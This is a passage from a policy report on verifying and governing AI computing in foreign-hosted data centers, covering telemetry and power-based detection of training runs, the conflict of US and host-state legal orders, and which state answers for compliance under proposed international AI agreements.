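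20,000 × 989 trillion operations per second × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 1.03 × 10^26 operations.

At full speed, the total would be just over the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's revoked order. But training rarely runs at full speed, and at 40 percent the total would be about 4 × 10^25, well below the threshold. The regulator could not tell from the bill alone whether the start-up exceeded it, and would need telemetry showing how heavily the chips were used. It would also need to know whether the start-up was renting chips from other companies.

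Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and expected large training runs to stand out in this telemetry because they use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, and the chips communicate in characteristic patterns. Earlier studies had identified different types of AI work with about 95 percent accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

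In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their software used nine measurements that the chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, and did not need access to the customer's model or data. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. About 3 percent of the other jobs looked like training, so an operator that ran 1,000 of them a day might have to investigate 30. The operator could reduce that number by checking only very large jobs.

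Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised jobs when the software had not seen that type of disguise before. The results also assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. This is a fair assumption when Microsoft monitors a tenant, because the tenant does not control the underlying machines. It is much less safe when the UAE monitors Microsoft, which could alter the readings before passing them on.

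### Measuring the chips independently

A host that does not trust the operator's telemetry could attach its own sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 AI models and 25 types of non-AI work. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models it had not seen. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the model.

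They then made 680 recordings in which they tried to make training look like inference. The improved software caught at least 99 percent of the runs disguised by three of the four methods. For the fourth, it caught only 48 to 88 percent at first, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule to detect the training update specifically. Disguising the work slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to detect forbidden work without needing examples of it. He recorded the current that an H200 GPU drew while it was idle or doing permitted inference, and trained software to flag anything else. In a day of testing, the software caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, mostly idle time.

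That error rate would be a problem at a large site. If each of 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. They could monitor a random sample instead. If a secret training run used 20,000 of the chips, a sample of 20 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and would produce only two or three false alarms an hour at the same error rate. But the operator decides where each job runs, so sampling works only if the operator does not know which chips the inspectors are watching.

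These experiments also used one chip at a time, and Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. An alarm in his test meant only that the chip was doing something undeclared. A cloud company with thousands of customers would struggle to declare every type of work in advance.

The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can increasingly improve a model's performance by using more computing when it answers questions, or by adapting it after the main training run. A host that watched only for large training runs could miss dangerous uses of a finished model. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), accept large training runs as an imperfect proxy for dangerous work, because nobody understands the dangers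 of AI well enough to ban only that work.

### Confidential computing and reports from the chips

Customers can prevent even the operator from reading their work. They can encrypt files in storage and in transit, and confidential computing extends the protection to data that a chip is processing. This greatly benefits a hospital using a cloud in Abu Dhabi, but it also means that a court order to the operator might give a regulator billing records and some telemetry without any readable model or patient records.

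Confidential computing leaves customer monitoring largely intact, because the operator would still know how many chips a hospital, for example, had rented. It mainly prevents the operator from monitoring workloads in detail, unless customers can eventually use the protected hardware to prove facts about their work, as Heim and colleagues hoped.

Chips could also report their location, which would help a host notice that one had left the country but would not show how it had been used before it left. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes attaching a protected processor to each chip to issue receipts for the chip's work. If the receipts accounted for a site's entire capacity, including idle time, the operator could show, without revealing what each customer was doing, that none of its chips had contributed to a forbidden training run.

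This would be the best evidence a host could get about workloads, but the technology is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the framework as at an early design stage. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the secure monitoring software such schemes would need does not yet exist.

The UAE would also have to trust the processor. If an American company designed it, Emirati officials might worry that it was sending extra information to Washington, or that the American operator could get it to issue false receipts. No single test can guarantee that a capable government hasn't tampered with a chip, so Cankaya and colleagues designed their network device to let each side check the other's equipment.

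### Staff, skills and legal access

A host government could begin monitoring facilities with people it already employs. Utility engineers can read meters, and customs officers can record chip types. Interpreting satellite images, however, takes some training, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's public method does not explain in detail how to analyze them.

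Customer monitoring needs auditors who understand cloud contracts and corporate ownership. More importantly, it needs a law requiring operators to hand over customer records. Malaysia's visits to data centers used by Speedmatrix showed that the right to enter a building is not enough. The law should also cover resellers such as Core42, which may know the customer better than the company running the machines does.

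The host will probably find it hardest to recruit people for workload monitoring. It needs engineers who have run large AI clusters, and the operators they would inspect can pay them more. A small national team could analyze logs from several sites, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that probes on the chips would probably require inspectors on site continuously. The host would also need legal permission to attach the probes, and clear rules on who would be liable if one damaged a server.

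A fast power meter, a chip inventory and daily copies of the allocation logs would be a sensible start for most hosts, and would not require hundreds of inspectors or access to customers' data. The UAE, for example, could combine these records to learn that a run on 20,000 chips had begun and which customer was responsible. Officials could then ask that customer for more information rather than trying to inspect every customer.

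### What a joint trial could settle

A joint trial could replace some of the simulations with real evidence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham had planned to test their method on real training across many GPUs but lacked the equipment. Microsoft and the UAE could provide it by setting aside, say, 2,000 chips in Abu Dhabi for a month, with separate power and network connections.

Microsoft's engineers would run a secret sequence of training, inference and other work. Emirati and American inspectors would try to identify each job, first from the power and traffic data alone and then with the operator's logs. They would then compare their answers with a sealed record of the jobs, which would show both governments how much the logs had helped. They could also record how many staff hours each method took and whether it exposed anything confidential.

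Kimpson's experiment shows why the inspectors would have to supervise the preparation too. If an operator secretly trained a model while the inspectors were recording examples of permitted work, the inspectors' software could learn to treat training as normal and then miss later violations with no sign of a fault. Recordings from one day are also not enough. In one check, software based on a few minutes of permitted inference wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same type of work on other days. Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions, then testing the software on known examples of training that closely resemble permitted work.

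The trial would have to last long enough to measure false alarms. Kimpson's software raised none during 0.475 hours of permitted text generation, but that test could not rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. To be 95 percent confident that a system would average less than one false alarm a week, the inspectors would need about three weeks without a false alarm.

An ordinary inspection could settle simpler questions, such as whether the chips matched the inventory and whether cables joined two halls into one cluster. It could establish what the chips had done the month before only if someone had kept reliable records. A successful trial would not guarantee that the operator would behave the same way afterward, so the host would have to keep its meter in place and repeat some tests without warning.

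## Which state's orders the operator follows when they conflict

A host government gets its best information about computing from the operator, but the operator also answers to its home state. It can usually obey both. A Google executive told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the company receives nearly 15,000 requests a year from the French authorities and answers 80 percent of them, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). An operator cannot obey both governments when one forbids what the other demands. No known court case has tested such a conflict over AI computing, so the evidence comes from older disputes about emails, bank records and sanctions.

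### From Microsoft Ireland to the CLOUD Act

In December 2013, a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States.

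The magistrate and a district judge sided with the government, but a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft in July 2016. It held that Congress had not meant the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the law behind the warrant, to apply to data stored abroad. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. Congress passed the CLOUD Act a month later. Prosecutors then obtained a new warrant under it, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

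The CLOUD Act requires a provider to preserve or disclose information in its "possession, custody, or control", whether or not that information is in the United States. In *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, Richard (2025) interprets this as covering data held by American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and even by non-American companies with American customers. The claim about non-American companies is too broad as stated, because a US court would also need jurisdiction over the company.

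The law covers companies that sell computer processing to the public, so it applies to rented chips as well as email. Microsoft controls its own records of who rented which chips in Abu Dhabi, so a US order could reach them wherever Microsoft stored them. It is less clear whether an order could reach customers' files. Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, told the inquiry that the company cannot supply data when customers keep the encryption keys in their own vaults. But Richard reports that France's cybersecurity agency considers encryption inadequate protection, because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too.

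Investigators need a warrant based on probable cause to get the contents of a customer's files. They can get records of the customer's machine use with a lesser court order, and the customer's name and payment details with a subpoena. Each of these demands requires an investigation, so the CLOUD Act would not support routine reporting of every large training run.

US intelligence agencies have a separate power under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. According to Richard, it lets them collect foreigners' data from American cloud companies without a warrant, even from servers abroad. Google's representative told the French inquiry that US law allows the company to publish the number of these requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

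### The limited grounds for refusing an American order

The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change an order to disclose a customer's content. The provider can do this only if the customer is neither an American nor a US resident and disclosure would create a real risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The judge then weighs, among other things, both governments' interests, the penalties the provider would face abroad, and whether investigators could get the information another way.

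A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* lists agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia, and talks with the European Union and Canada. It does not list the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia.

If Emirati law forbade a disclosure, Microsoft could not use the Act's procedure. It would have to rely on comity, the principle that courts should respect other countries' laws where they can. That argument failed in 1984, when an American appeals court upheld a fine of $25,000 a day, $1.825 million in total, against the Bank of Nova Scotia for its delay in producing records that Cayman Islands secrecy law protected.

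The agreements also help foreign governments. American law normally bars US providers from giving the contents of customers' communications directly to a foreign government. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, three American statutes no longer prevent a provider from complying with a partner's order under an agreement, but the provider may still object if it believes the agreement does not properly apply. The British agreement took effect in October 2022. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* reports that the United Kingdom sent American companies 20,142 requests within two years.

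Salgado (2025), in *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*, argues that such concessions can serve American interests by building foreign trust in US companies. That would give Washington a reason to offer Malaysia or the UAE an agreement. But CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements* notes that foreign governments must meet certain standards to qualify, and the Justice Department describes the intended partners as having robust protections for privacy and civil liberties. The Gulf monarchies would probably struggle to meet those standards.

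### What Microsoft could not promise the French Senate

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked him to guarantee that Microsoft would never transfer French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' consent. "No, I cannot guarantee that," he replied, as quoted in the Sénat's *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails*. According to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*, he said that Microsoft had to comply with a valid American order, but that no such order had affected a European company or public body.

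Eleven months later, the National Assembly's inquiry pressed Microsoft, Google and Amazon on the same point. Its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked what they would do once they had exhausted their appeals against a US order. De Bilbao said Microsoft challenged such requests in court and had never handed over data from a European public administration. She also disclosed one case involving a private company in the previous three years. Amazon's representative said the question had never arisen for his company. Google's representative said it cooperated with judges, whether German, Chilean, American or French. Chatelain took Microsoft's and Amazon's failure to answer plainly to mean that they would comply.

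If US and host-state orders conflicted, an American cloud company would probably try to narrow or delay the US order, then obey its home courts. The single disclosure suggests that such conflicts are rare, although secrecy rules might keep intelligence requests out of the count. Microsoft could not give France a guarantee, so the UAE should not expect one either.

### When the host demands customer logs

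Suppose a UAE law requires cloud companies to report on large customers. A power meter in Abu Dhabi indicates a big training run, and the regulator gives Microsoft ten days to hand over its logs for a French start-up renting 20,000 H100s. Microsoft has promised the start-up confidentiality in their contract.

American law only partly limits what the operator can give the regulator. The ban on disclosure to foreign governments covers the contents of customers' communications and files, but companies may hand over other records, such as who rented which chips and when. The ban could apply if the regulator also wanted the start-up's training data, though it is less clear that it covers files that a local subsidiary discloses from a server in Abu Dhabi. If it does, the UAE might have to ask the US Justice Department for legal assistance. The department says that a growing number of such requests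 has strained its resources and slowed its responses, so the training run could easily finish before the UAE gets the data.

European law might protect some of the logs. Richard explains that under article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign authority's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. Companies that break the regulation's transfer rules risk fines of up to 4 percent of their worldwide turnover. But chip-allocation logs mostly describe machines and a corporate customer, and Microsoft could remove the names of the start-up's employees before handing them over.

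Microsoft would also have to consider its contract with the start-up. Cloud contracts usually permit disclosures that the law requires, and de Bilbao said that Microsoft passes government requests on to its customers. If the contract did not permit such disclosures, the start-up could sue for damages, but the UAE could do Microsoft much more harm by fining its local subsidiary or refusing a permit for its next building.

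Microsoft would therefore probably tell the start-up about the order, ask the regulator to narrow it, and then comply. If the customer were a US defence contractor, however, Washington might forbid the disclosure on security grounds, and Microsoft would probably refuse the regulator while the two governments negotiated. A host's reporting law would thus be least effective when the customer has ties to the home government.

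### When the home state orders a tenant cut off

Suppose Microsoft rents 5,000 H100s in Johor to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. The tenant pays its bills and breaks no Malaysian law, but the chips it rents amount to more than six times the threshold in the US remote-access rule. The Commerce Department could withhold new chips from the site until Microsoft dropped the tenant. The Treasury could go further and put the tenant on its main sanctions list, which would generally bar American companies from doing business with it.

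Microsoft might try to keep serving the tenant through its Malaysian subsidiary. Most US sanctions do not directly bind a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary, but they bar American staff from helping it, and the subsidiary could hardly run Azure without Microsoft's engineers in Redmond.

The penalties would make defiance very unattractive. A wilful breach of sanctions can bring up to 20 years in prison. For export controls, the civil penalty is just under $375,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would raise it to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value. If the tenant paid $2 an hour for each chip, one month's rent would be

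5,000 × $2 × 720 hours = $7.2 million,

and the maximum under the bill would be $28.8 million for that month alone.

Malaysia appears to have no general law that would forbid Microsoft to comply with foreign sanctions, whereas the EU and China have statutes that forbid companies to comply with certain ones. The tenant could sue for breach of contract and ask a Malaysian court to order Microsoft to continue the service. The tenant's chances would depend on the contract, since many cloud contracts allow a provider to stop when sanctions require it.

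A small conflict of this kind has already arisen in France. The United States has sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, whom France does not consider a criminal. Google's representative confirmed to the Assembly's inquiry that Guillou could not open a Gmail account, even for private use. Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself.

An Indian case ended differently. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court had ruled. But the sanctions were European, so Microsoft was not defying its home state. It would have had much less freedom to restore the services if the US Treasury had imposed the sanctions.

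In Johor, Microsoft would therefore almost certainly cut the tenant off. It might first negotiate a short period for the tenant to retrieve its data, if the US government allowed one. Malaysia would probably protest but take no further action, because it would want the next shipment of chips.

### Who can stop the computing, and who can keep it running

The table compares what each government can do if an American company operates the data center.

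| Lever | State | How quickly it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to staff who run the control plane | Home | Minutes | Customers elsewhere may lose trust in the company |
| Withholding software updates | Home | Days to months | Machines keep running, with growing security risks |
| Refusing chip licences | Home | Months | Chips already on the site still work |
| Entry and search | Host | Hours | Useful logs may be abroad or encrypted |
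| Cutting electricity | Host | Minutes | Stops every tenant on the site |
| Seizing the building and chips | Host | Days | The operator can disable its software; future supplies would be at risk |

Either government can stop the computing but would struggle to keep it going if the other objected. If Microsoft cut the tenant off, Malaysia could seize the 5,000 H100s in Johor, but the servers would lack a working control plane. Skilled engineers could erase them and install other software, but that might take weeks, and by then the tenant would probably have rented chips elsewhere.

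Experts disagree about how long a cloud could last without updates. Microsoft France's technology director told the Assembly's inquiry that systems would not stop overnight and that the risks would take six months or more to become serious. Chatelain cited an estimate by France's cybersecurity agency that attackers take five days on average to find and exploit an unpatched flaw. Both could be right, because a machine can run normally while it is open to attack.

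Quinn Emanuel, an American law firm that handles investment disputes, notes in its alert *AI Data Center Buildout* that a host government has more practical leverage after a company has built a data center than it had while competing for the project.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) warns that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that even close allies' laws do not always fit American interests. If much of the American AI industry depended on foreign sites, host governments could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, and moving away would be slow and expensive. The paper compares such dependence, with reservations, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips.

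Brookings sets out questions for a nine-month research project funded by Google's charitable arm, and gives no example of a host using such powers against an AI data center. Its warning is more convincing for the Gulf as a whole than for a single data center. The UAE would gain little by threatening one site that Microsoft could replace, and would frighten other investors. It would have much more influence if American companies did a large share of their frontier training there and had no spare capacity at home.

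### What an investment treaty could recover

If Malaysia seized the chips in Johor, Microsoft might be able to claim compensation under an investment treaty. These treaties let a foreign investor take a government to international arbitration, usually for seizing property or treating the investor unfairly. Quinn Emanuel explains that they can protect leases, permits and grid connections as well as buildings.

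Microsoft would first need a treaty that covered it. As far as is publicly known, the United States has no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia. An American company can sometimes get protection by investing through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host state, but some treaties exclude shell companies, and a tribunal may reject an arrangement made after the dispute became foreseeable.

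The claim would also depend on what the host had done. An Emirati law that required every large cloud company to report its customers would be hard to challenge, because tribunals usually accept fair, general regulation and many treaties have security exceptions. Seizing Microsoft's chips to punish it for obeying US orders would be much easier to challenge. A treaty with Malaysia would not let Microsoft claim compensation from the United States for the income it lost by dropping the tenant.

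Arbitration is too slow to decide who controls a data center during a crisis. Huawei filed a claim against Sweden in January 2022 for excluding it from the country's 5G networks on security grounds, and Quinn Emanuel's 2026 alert still lists the case as pending. Vattenfall, a Swedish energy company, claimed €4.3 billion from Germany for closing two nuclear plants early and settled for €1.425 billion in 2021, nine years after it filed.

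Tribunals usually award money rather than order a government to restore a permit, though the threat of a large award could make a host more careful. The World Bank's arbitration center found that states paid or settled about 90 percent of the damages awards whose outcome was known. For Microsoft, a treaty would therefore work somewhat like insurance against seizure, but it would do little to protect a customer's training run.

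### The drone strikes of March 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Brookings reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

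Neither a host's promise of security nor a US licence condition could have stopped the drones. Agreements such as the one between Microsoft and G42 can require guards, locks and staff checks, which are useful against thieves and spies. Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety. Underground halls and air defences would help, but they are expensive and might fail against repeated attacks by cheap drones.

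An attack could also create a new conflict of orders. The home state might want an operator to move sensitive work out of the country at once, while the host might want it to keep hospitals and banks running locally. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the two aims coincided. Amazon told the French inquiry that it had helped the Ukrainian government put more than ten petabytes of data from 42 public authorities out of reach of the strikes. An operator can move data out quickly if the host agrees, but it cannot move thousands of AI chips that quickly.

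Monitoring records need the same protection. If the only copy of a customer's logs were in the damaged building, neither government could later establish what had run there. The UAE could keep its own copy at a second site, and the two governments could agree to keep a third copy abroad.

### What a published clause or a court ruling would settle

The Microsoft–G42 agreement and the American chip licences may already contain rules for conflicting orders, but nobody has published them. A useful clause would require the operator to tell both governments about a conflict, unless a court had ordered secrecy, and to preserve the logs while the governments discussed it. It could bar a tenant from further training but allow it, say, 30 days to retrieve its files. It would also state who had to pay if the tenant had done nothing wrong under the host's law.

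Microsoft and G42 could not exempt themselves from American sanctions, so the US government would have to grant the 30 days through a licence or an agreement with the UAE. Publishing that commitment would tell tenants how much warning to expect and make it more embarrassing for Washington to ignore.

A court case could clarify what "control" means. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has European staff and its own copy of the source code, and Amazon says that nobody outside Europe can operate it. An American judge might still decide that the parent company controls its subsidiary's records. That ruling would expose a weakness in sovereign clouds. A ruling for Amazon would show American companies how to put customer logs beyond the reach of US courts.

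The judge might also have to decide how much weight to give the law of a country without a CLOUD Act agreement. If the judge gave Emirati secrecy law little weight, the UAE would have a stronger reason to seek an agreement or to insist on local control of the logs. A Malaysian court could decide whether American sanctions excuse a cloud company from a contract in Johor. Operators may prefer to avoid such rulings. Microsoft restored Nayara's service before the Delhi court could rule, and more than four years of litigation over the emails in Dublin ended without a decision from the Supreme Court.

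## Who would answer for this computing under an international agreement

The disputes so far have mostly concerned which government an operator must obey. If governments agreed to limit AI training, they would also have to decide which of them was responsible for compliance at each data center. Suppose the United States, the UAE and France all join an agreement that bans training runs above 10^26 operations. A French start-up rents 20,000 H100s from Microsoft in Abu Dhabi, trains a model on them at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, and passes the limit after about 146 days without anyone stopping it. The UAE is the host state, the United States is the operator's home state, and France is the customer's. Any of the three could be in breach, depending on how the agreement words their duties.

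### Territory, jurisdiction and control

Treaties that regulate private activity usually bind each state for what happens in its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control.

"Territory" is the clearest of these terms. The chips are in Abu Dhabi, so if each state promised to prevent prohibited training runs only on its own territory, only the UAE would be responsible for runs on those chips. The United States could let its companies train anything they liked in the Gulf without violating the agreement, and those companies would have a reason to move their largest runs there.

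"Jurisdiction" is broader and vaguer. The United States has nationality jurisdiction over Microsoft, as France does over the start-up, so a rule that uses the word could bind all three governments. But American lawyers could argue that a place under US jurisdiction means something like a ship or a military base, not a hall that an American company rents abroad. Each government might also assume that another was handling the matter.

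"Control" normally refers to a state's own power over a place or an activity. Microsoft's engineers can operate the servers from Redmond, but that does not give the US government control of them. This might be different if the US government had ordered the computing run.

Weapons treaties often combine territory, jurisdiction and control. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections of peaceful nuclear activities in their territory, under their jurisdiction or under their control anywhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires each state to extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad, but only to "natural persons", which excludes companies. A similar clause in an AI agreement would cover an American engineer who ran a forbidden computing job in Abu Dhabi, but not Microsoft.

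### Due diligence and shared responsibility

International law does not usually treat a private company's conduct as the act of a state unless the state directed or controlled it, so the start-up's run would not automatically put any government in breach. A government would break the agreement if it failed to do what it had promised about such companies.

Such promises are often duties of due diligence. A government must take reasonable steps, given its means and what it knew or should have known, but it does not guarantee the result. International courts have read even words such as "ensure" and "prevent" this way, so drafters who want a guarantee should write one explicitly.

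The classic case is *Corfu Channel*. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed dozens of sailors. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The court did not find that Albania had laid them. It would not infer Albania's knowledge merely from its control of the waters, but because that control made it hard for Britain to gather evidence, the court allowed Britain to rely more on circumstantial proof.

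By the same reasoning, the data center's location would not prove that the UAE knew about the run. Four months of power meter readings that showed signs of large-scale training would be much stronger evidence, especially if officials had never asked Microsoft about them. The case against the United States would rest on Microsoft's records in Redmond. If American officials had the authority to demand those records and never did, they could hardly claim to have taken reasonable steps.

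Both governments could then be in breach, each for its own failure, and neither could use the other's breach as an excuse. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, if two states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state can pursue either one, but it cannot recover more than its total loss.

Under a due diligence standard, a host state that doesn't monitor the computing on its territory can be held responsible for less, because it knows less. An agreement could prevent this by requiring minimum steps, such as keeping an inventory of chips and passing a law that makes operators report large computing runs.

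### What the draft agreements say about foreign operators

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, has published the most detailed draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Governments would have to report training runs above 10^22 operations in advance and ban those above 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps both thresholds. The start-up in Abu Dhabi would pass the first threshold in 21 minutes and the second in about 35 hours.

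Each government would agree "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to violate the ban. The draft defines 20 terms but not "jurisdiction", and no article specifically covers data centers run by foreign companies. The clause could therefore bind the UAE alone or all three governments.

The inspection clause is clearer. If the coalition's executive council calls for a surprise inspection, the state where the site is located has 24 hours to grant access. That duty would fall on the UAE even if every record the inspectors wanted were in Redmond.

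The reporting duty would be harder for a host to meet. Before a run above 10^22 operations, a government must provide all the training code and give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to all the data. The UAE has neither the code nor the data, and might have no legal right to get them from the start-up. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to be at the site, so by joining, the UAE would be agreeing to let Chinese inspectors into Microsoft's data center. The inspectors would have to approve the run in writing, and the draft gives Emirati officials no say in the decision.

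Scher and colleagues discuss a cross-border case in the commentary on their article on AI research. A company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and each state is responsible for stopping the part that happens under its authority. If the same rule applied to training, the UAE would answer for hosting the run, the United States for operating the machines, and France for the start-up's decision to train the model.

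Other proposals leave the question open or focus on the host. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, co-written by Andrea Miotti, would ban training above a set level everywhere, but a worldwide ban would still need a rule for who enforces it at each site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* defines a data center operator as "some actor who has responsibility for it" and leaves the institutional details aside. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, but only two include know-your-customer checks by compute providers. The proposals therefore rely much more on access to buildings, which the host can grant, than on customer records, which the operator holds.

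The host state might not join the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes an agreement among NATO members and China, which would leave out the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. A limit on computing within members' territory would not apply in Abu Dhabi, but a limit on each member's companies would still bind the United States. The MIRI draft tries to close this gap with a presumption against chip sales to countries outside the agreement. It also cites Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A Gulf state could accept AI inspections in the same way.

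### Incapable or unwilling

Whether the UAE deserved help or punishment for missing the run would depend on why it missed it. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They admit that nobody can prove this statistically and offer it as a useful starting assumption. They attribute most apparent violations to three other causes, all of which could apply in Abu Dhabi.

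One problem is that an undefined word such as "jurisdiction" would invite countries to test its limits. The 1972 treaty on missile defences, for example, required certain radars to be on the "periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometers inside its border, which was arguably allowed, then built another about 700 kilometers inside.

Governments may also lack the capacity to comply. A treaty on sulphur emissions binds states but aims to change what power companies and drivers do, so each government has to build a working system of domestic regulation. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it covered. Most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help. The UAE is rich, but it would be in a similar position if it had to report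 training code it could not obtain.

The third cause is delay, because even a willing host would need time to pass a reporting law, install meters and hire auditors. Chayes and Chayes would address these problems with clearer rules, technical assistance and transition periods, and would rarely use sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that good compliance may only show that governments choose easy treaties. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes. Rehearsals may still matter, because the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Difficult music corresponds to a "deep" agreement, one that makes states act very differently from how they otherwise would have.

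Their argument has a simple mathematical core. Suppose a state gains *G* once by cheating and then loses *L* in each of the *T* periods for which others punish it. If it values each period at a fraction *δ* of the one before, punishment deters cheating only when

*G* ≤ *L*(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ).

With *δ* at 0.95, the value they use, two periods of punishment outweigh a gain of up to 1.85 times *L*, and permanent punishment outweighs a gain of up to 19 times *L*. In their example of two countries with 100 percent tariffs, two periods of punishment can support a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating.

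A strict limit on AI training would be very deep by this standard. Companies would have to give up potentially valuable models, the leading country would have to give up part of its advantage, and a cheater might finish a model before any punishment began. Governments would be less tempted to cheat if they believed, as Scher and colleagues do, that a forbidden model would endanger them too.

Both arguments matter when a host lacks the operator's records. The UAE would need help getting Microsoft's logs if it had demanded them and Microsoft had refused, but help would change little if the UAE had never asked because it wanted to keep its tenants. Malaysia seemed to have both problems in the Megaspeed affair.

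An agreement should accept a host state's inability to obtain records as a defence only if the state had passed a reporting law, requested the records and promptly notified the other members when it could not get them. If the US government had forbidden Microsoft to hand them over, the United States should answer for the missing records.

Punishing the United States would be much harder than punishing the UAE. Finke expects reputational damage to be the main reason states comply when members cannot shut down each other's AI development. In the MIRI draft, the executive council decides whether a violation has occurred. Its first members would be the United States and China, and its decisions would generally require both to agree, so the United States, unlike the UAE, could probably block a finding against itself.

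The host would also suffer most from the draft agreement's harshest measures. As a last resort, members could attack AI hardware, and an attack on a data center in Abu Dhabi would hit UAE territory even if Microsoft were at fault. If the UAE withdrew from the agreement, it would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable the large chip clusters on its territory, apparently including those owned by American companies.

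Scher and colleagues mention that countries could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner's government withdrew from the agreement. This would give the host more power. Gulf states could host American data centers on these terms, but the US government would be unlikely to give them such leverage.

### Nuclear material, leased aircraft and rockets

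Other industries have had to divide oversight between countries, and each offers part of an answer.

The UAE's nuclear regulator already keeps the national records of nuclear material, including material at the Barakah power plant, which a South Korean-led consortium built. It reports to the IAEA, which checks the records. The United States adds conditions through the 2009 nuclear agreement, in which the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. For computing, the UAE could similarly keep the chip register while the United States imposed conditions through export licences.

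The comparison with nuclear fuel works better for hardware than for workloads. Inspectors can measure nuclear fuel after use, but a chip looks the same whether it has run a chatbot or a forbidden training job. The UAE's register could therefore account for every chip on day 147 without showing what the chips had run. Supplier conditions can also fail. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq's nuclear weapons program obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany, where export controls should have been among the strongest.

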